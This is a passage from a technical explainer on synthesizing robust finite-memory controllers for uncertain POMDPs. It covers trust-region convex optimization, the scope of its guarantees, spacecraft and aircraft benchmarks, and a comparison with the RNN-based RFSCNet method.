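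After a correct first turn, the agent's value is 0.8(1 − p), which is 0.56 at the start. The linear program therefore predicts an initial value of 0.072 + 0.32p. This prediction grows with p, so the solver raises p as far as the trust region allows. The probability of turning right can fall from 0.7 to no lower than 0.28, which gives p = 0.72. The whole run takes six linear programs.

| δ | Proposed p | Predicted value | Exact robust value | Result |
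|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.72 | 0.302 | 0.161 | rejected |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.264 | 0.192 | accepted |
| 1.50 | 0.24 | 0.250 | 0.146 | rejected |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.168 | rejected |
| 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.230 | 0.184 | rejected |
| 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.220 | 0.195 | returned |

Every prediction is too high. The first five meet the threshold, so without the exact check the algorithm would have wrongly accepted those controllers as solutions.

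The acceptance rule is looser than the one in the original method. Mao and colleagues widen the trust region only if the actual improvement is close to or greater than the predicted one. In the second row of the table, the linear program predicted a gain of 0.096, but the actual gain was 0.024, a quarter as much. Their rule would typically accept this step but leave δ unchanged. The 2021 algorithm widens the region after any gain, and in this run it then rejects three proposals in a row.

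The looser rule allows larger steps, and there is evidence that this makes the search faster. In their journal study of parametric models, Cubuktepe and colleagues compared the same kind of loop with an SCP method that is guaranteed to converge but does no model checking between rounds. On a drone model with 1,053 parameters and a required success probability of 0.95, their loop took 4 rounds and 3 seconds. The other method took 2,212 rounds and 995 seconds, because its linearization was accurate only very close to the previous solution.

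### Sound but not complete

A controller that passes the check meets the specification for every allowed choice of probabilities. Linearization errors and leftover penalties don't affect this guarantee, because the check uses neither linearization nor penalties. The guarantee does depend on the accuracy of the numerical calculation and on the model's assumptions, including that the intervals contain the true probabilities and that the agent always reaches a goal state.

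The algorithm stops unsuccessfully when δ falls below 0.0001, which takes 24 rejections in a row from the initial δ of 1.5. It then returns a controller that misses the threshold. A controller that meets the threshold may still exist, so the user can try another starting point.

Whether the search succeeds can depend on where it starts. Suppose an agent passes two junctions that look the same and earns 1 for turning left at both, 0.5 for turning right at both and nothing otherwise. A memoryless controller that turns left with probability p at each junction earns p² + 0.5(1 − p)² on average, which falls until p = 1/3 and then rises. If the controller must earn at least 0.6, a search that starts at p = 0.3 moves towards p = 0 and gets stuck with a reward near 0.5, while one that starts at p = 0.4 moves towards p = 1 and succeeds. Restarting from a different point helps in such cases, but repeated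 failures don't prove that no suitable controller exists.

The user also has to set the number of memory states in advance. In the test case above, no memoryless controller can reach a threshold of 0.25, but a controller with two memory states has a robust value of almost 0.8. Choosing a large memory does not reliably solve this problem, because a larger controller has more variables to optimize. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* that the search may then get stuck in worse local optima.

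The search may not always end at a local optimum, although Cubuktepe and colleagues describe their solutions as locally optimal. For the parametric version, they argue that the accepted values must converge because they only improve and are bounded. That does not rule out a better controller nearby. Mao and colleagues went further for their own method, claiming that its successive solutions converge to a single point. Luo, Elango and Açıkmeşe (2024), in *Remarks on "Successive Convexification"*, found an error in the proof of that claim and could restore the result only under stricter assumptions. The 2021 algorithm has a different acceptance rule, so the repaired proof does not directly apply to it.

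One can prove that no controller exists if the search is limited to a narrower class. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) considers only controllers that have a fixed number of memory states and never randomize. There are finitely many of these, so the problem is decidable, though NP-complete. A negative answer doesn't rule out randomized controllers, such as the one with a robust value of 0.2 in the test case above.

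## How well do the controllers perform, and what does the guarantee cover?

The algorithm can miss good controllers, so its practical value depends on how often it finds them. Cubuktepe and colleagues tested it on two problems, keeping a spacecraft clear of other objects in orbit and helping an aircraft avoid an intruder.

### Spacecraft and aircraft

The spacecraft follows one of 36 fixed orbits and uses no fuel while it stays there. It can switch wherever another orbit passes within 250 km, but a switch may fail and leave it in an unintended orbit. Each orbit has 200 time steps, but the controller can distinguish only 40 locations along it, so about five steps in a row look the same. The probabilities of switching successfully and of locating other objects correctly both lie in [0.50, 0.95]. The aim is to complete one orbit without a close encounter.

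This model has 36,048 states for a memoryless controller and 349,480 for a controller with five memory states. A finer version with 600 time steps per orbit has 108,000 states, or 342,750 with two memory states. After 20 minutes of computation, the controllers from the three larger models were all better than the one from the smallest model, although each round took longer.

In the runs that Cubuktepe and colleagues plotted, the spacecraft switched orbits 17 times with the memoryless controller and 4 times with the controller that had five memory states. The average path length fell from 375 steps without memory to 188 with it. A full orbit takes 200 steps, so the memoryless spacecraft took nearly twice that long to finish one.

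To see what robustness adds, they also computed controllers for fixed probabilities and evaluated them under the intervals. All of these controllers missed the specification, and the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. That increase is a worst-case figure. A controller built for fixed probabilities may perform well when the real ones are close to them, and the experiment did not measure how much worse the robust controllers perform in that case. Robust controllers also took roughly ten times as long to compute.

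A second test minimized fuel use, with narrower intervals of [0.90, 0.95] and a penalty of 10,000 newton-seconds for each close encounter. The worst-case expected cost was 178 for the memoryless controller and 153 for the controller with five memory states. Given the penalty, a cost of 153 means at most about 0.015 encounters per orbit on average. Cubuktepe and colleagues report no costs for the two finer models, where the robust check had numerical problems. This matters more than a failure elsewhere in the algorithm would, because the guarantee depends entirely on the check.

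The aircraft model is the largest in the paper, with 476,009 states. The pilot responds to advice with a probability in [0.70, 0.90], and the aircraft can locate the intruder only to within 300 feet. It must reach its target while staying at least 400 feet from the intruder. Cubuktepe and colleagues tried three intervals for the probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction: [0.2, 0.8], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6]. The algorithm found a controller for each within minutes.

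The paper lists success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76, in order from the widest interval to the narrowest. This order is probably reversed, with 0.76 belonging to the widest interval. The widest interval allows everything the narrowest does, so a controller that guarantees 0.997 against the widest must guarantee at least as much against the narrowest. If the listed order were right, the algorithm would have produced a controller with only 0.76 for the narrowest interval, even though the one it produced for the widest would do far better there. When Cubuktepe and colleagues evaluated the controller for the narrowest interval under the widest, its success probability was 0.55.

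They also ran the group's 2020 method on the same problems. It ran out of memory on every model except the smallest spacecraft model, where it did slightly better than the 2021 algorithm. To compare the methods on aircraft, they had to build two coarser models with 18,718 states. The 2020 method found a slightly better controller on one but took longer, and the 2021 algorithm found a better controller faster on the other.

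The 2021 algorithm therefore handles larger models but doesn't find better controllers for small ones. The switch from quadratic to linear programs probably saves more computation than dualization does. The spacecraft and aircraft models average no more than two transitions per state, so few states can have enough successors to make a list of corners very long.

### A test against neural networks

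The 2021 experiments included no competitor from outside the group's own line of convex methods. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced one, RFSCNet, which learns a controller's memory instead of fixing its size and optimizing every entry. The team behind it again included Suilen, Topcu and Jansen.

RFSCNet starts from one ordinary POMDP inside the uncertainty set and computes a quick approximate policy for it. This is usually QMDP, which picks actions as though the agent will see the true state from the next step onwards. RFSCNet simulates the policy 256 times and trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate it. It then groups the network's internal states into a small number of clusters, which become the memory states of a finite-state controller. The robust value of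 such a controller can be computed exactly as in the 2021 algorithm. A linear program then finds probabilities within the intervals that are bad for this controller, and RFSCNet repeats the cycle on the resulting POMDP. After 50 cycles, it returns the best controller it has found. Like the 2021 algorithm, it is not guaranteed to find the best possible controller.

Galesloot and colleagues compared the two methods on four problems with between 4,261 and 13,552 states. Aircraft is a smaller version of the collision problem. In Avoid, an agent keeps away from patrols whose speed is uncertain. In Evade, it must get past a faster pursuer, and in Intercept, catch a robot before the robot leaves through one of two exits. Each action costs 1, and a crash or capture adds 100. The table gives worst-case expected costs, so lower is better. SCP is the 2021 algorithm, and the RFSCNet columns give the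 median and the best of 20 runs. The lower bound is the cost for an agent that sees the full state, and no controller can go below it.

| Problem | Lower bound | SCP, 3 memory states | SCP, 9 memory states | RFSCNet, median | RFSCNet, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.91 | 102.10 |
| Avoid | 18.05 | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.29 | 18.20 |
| Evade | 31.19 | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.95 | 37.10 |
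| Intercept | 16.99 | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 | 31.61 |

With three memory states, SCP clearly beat RFSCNet on Intercept, practically tied with it on Evade and lost on the other two problems. With nine, the same limit that RFSCNet had, SCP lost on all four. RFSCNet's median on Avoid is within 2% of the lower bound, so little improvement is possible there. Its weak result on Intercept may come from QMDP, which assigns no value to gathering information, although doing so helps on Intercept. RFSCNet's runs also varied far more on Intercept than on the other problems.

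SCP was usually faster than RFSCNet. The running times come from an earlier preprint, in which Galesloot and colleagues timed RFSCNet in its most computationally demanding configuration, so they overstate how long the version in the cost table takes.

| Problem | SCP, 3 memory states | SCP, 9 memory states | RFSCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19 min | 36 min | 176 min |
| Avoid | 36 min | 104 min | 166 min |
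| Evade | 15 min | 61 min | 86 min |
| Intercept | 31 min | 54 min | 42 min |

Galesloot and colleagues suggest adding the two SCP times, because a user doesn't know in advance which memory size will work. Even then, SCP is faster on every problem but Intercept. But SCP could use several processor cores, while each RFSCNet run had only one.

The comparison is limited because SCP ran once per memory size from its default starting point, although Cubuktepe and colleagues recommend another start when the search fails. The largest model tested is also about 35 times smaller than the 2021 aircraft model, so the results don't show whether RFSCNet could handle problems of that size.

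### Why more memory made the results worse

If the search can choose the memory updates, as in the 2021 formulation, more memory cannot make the best controller worse. For Intercept, making three copies of each memory state in SCP's three-state controller, with every copy behaving like the original, gives a nine-state controller with the same cost of 31.57. The best nine-state controller therefore has a cost of at most 31.57, but SCP returned one with a cost of 101.12.

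The cause is the search, which may get stuck in worse local optima when it has more variables to optimize. The starting point may also contribute. The 2021 algorithm begins with equal probabilities everywhere, so all memory states act alike and it makes no difference which one the controller moves to. In the example with two look-alike junctions, the slope of the success probability with respect to q, the chance of switching memory states, is zero at this point. Changing q alone doesn't help until the memory states begin to act differently, and small early differences may determine where the search ends up.

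SCP's performance worsened mostly at larger memory sizes. On Aircraft, its cost stayed near 116 for three, four, eight and nine memory states, then jumped to 157 for sixteen, while RFSCNet's median stayed between 102.95 and 103.75 over the same range. On Evade, SCP's cost rose from 38 to about 40 and then to 147. With only three memory states, though, SCP did better than RFSCNet on Evade, at 37.98 against 38.69. These results are consistent with the spacecraft experiment, where five memory states clearly beat one. SCP users currently have to try several sizes to find one that is large enough for the task but small enough for the search.

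Evade is an odd test of robustness, because a method can apparently do well on it while ignoring the uncertainty. In the preprint, a network trained only on the midpoints of the intervals reached a median worst-case cost of 36.64, lower than SCP and every RFSCNet configuration. *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025) examines which benchmarks are suitable. It proposes new ones and shows that a planner that assumes a naive nature can't solve them. It also provides upper bounds for judging a policy, since a cost such as 116 is hard to interpret without knowing what was possible.

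### What the computed value guarantees

For controllers with memory, the robust value that SCP and RFSCNet report is defined slightly differently from the one in the problem statement. In the 2021 problem, nature chooses probabilities once for each state and action, and they stay fixed for the whole run. The calculation uses the product of the model and the controller's memory, so rectangularity applies to each pair of world state and memory state. Nature can therefore choose different probabilities for the same world state and action depending on the controller's memory state.

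For example, suppose an agent twice calls a hidden coin toss and earns 1 for each correct call, and the probability of heads is somewhere in [0.4, 0.6]. A controller with two memory states calls heads the first time and tails the second. If the coin has one fixed probability p of heads, the agent expects to earn p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is. In the product model, nature can set p to 0.4 for the first toss and 0.6 for the second, so the computed value is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the specification requires at least 0.9, the check rejects the controller even though it meets the specification for every fixed p.

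Galesloot and colleagues proved that the computed cost is never lower than the true worst case, so a controller that passes the check is safe, but the check may also reject safe controllers. The two costs are equal for a memoryless controller, because nature has no memory states to distinguish. The gap between them does not explain SCP's poor results with nine memory states. The copied controller described above would also score 31.57 in the product model, since nature gains nothing from telling identical copies apart.

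The guarantee is pessimistic, but it also covers more than the problem requires. Galesloot and colleagues also proved that, in the product model, nature cannot do any more harm by changing its choice at every step. A controller that passes the check therefore meets its specification even if the probabilities drift during the run, as long as they stay within the intervals. In the coin example, 0.8 is the exact value if the coin's bias can change between tosses.

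Whether probabilities stay fixed depends on what causes the uncertainty. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind changes from one moment to the next. For uncertain MDPs with rectangular intervals, this distinction does not matter in the usual settings. The agent sees the state and needs no memory, so letting the probabilities change over time does not make the worst case any worse. A POMDP agent does use memory, and the worst-case probabilities can depend on what has happened so far. Bovy and colleagues give a small rectangular example where the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ with fixed probabilities and 65½ with changing ones.

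The difference is small there, but a second assumption, the order in which nature and the agent move, can matter much more. In another of their examples, the best guaranteed reward is 150 if nature commits before the agent acts and 30 if nature sees the action first. That example is not rectangular, but they show that the order can still matter under some forms of rectangularity.

Bovy and colleagues used these distinctions to sort six earlier papers. They class the 2020 and 2021 papers as assuming fixed probabilities, with nature choosing first. In the four methods from other groups, nature chooses anew at each step, after seeing the agent's action. The two families therefore solve different problems, and comparing their best values directly can mislead. Bovy and colleagues also found that one of the four papers defines the problem with a fixed model but solves it with changing probabilities.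 The 2021 algorithm has a similar mismatch when its controllers have memory. Cubuktepe and colleagues state the problem with fixed probabilities, as the classification says, but their check is stricter than that problem requires.

This kind of check is possible only because the controller is finite. Krale and colleagues point out that evaluating policies in general requires finding a worst-case nature, which is itself hard to compute. They developed a method for doing this and found it accurate in their experiments.

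### Outside the intervals

No version of the guarantee applies if the true probabilities lie outside the intervals. For example, the worst case of the aircraft controller built for [0.4, 0.6] fell to 0.55 when the intruder could behave as [0.2, 0.8] allows. Estimating intervals from data leaves some risk of missing the true probabilities, and this risk grows with the number of intervals. If an engineer estimates 100 independent intervals with 99% confidence each, the chance that all of them contain the true value is only about 37%. Being 99% sure of all 100 requires 99.99% confidence in each. That takes more data or wider intervals, and wider intervals lower the value that any controller can guarantee.

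Intervals can also allow combinations of probabilities that cannot occur. If the unknown quantity is a car's mass, a single number affects every transition. Separate intervals allow the car to be heavy in one state and light in the next. The guarantee still holds, but it covers these impossible cases as well as the possible ones.

A finite list of complete models avoids this problem, because each model can describe one consistent car. In a hidden-model POMDP, the true model is one of a given set of POMDPs, and the agent doesn't know which. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) compute a single finite-state controller for all the models, using gradients to improve it. Lexpop, a framework by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), aims to improve the limited scalability of POMDP solvers, which gets worse when one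 policy has to work across several models. The guarantee covers only the models on the list, so it doesn't apply to a car whose mass is between two listed values.

Other recent work considers specifications beyond collecting rewards on the way to a goal. Latha and colleagues, who linked uncertain POMDPs to stochastic games in 2026, studied omega-regular objectives, which set requirements for runs that never end. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charging station.
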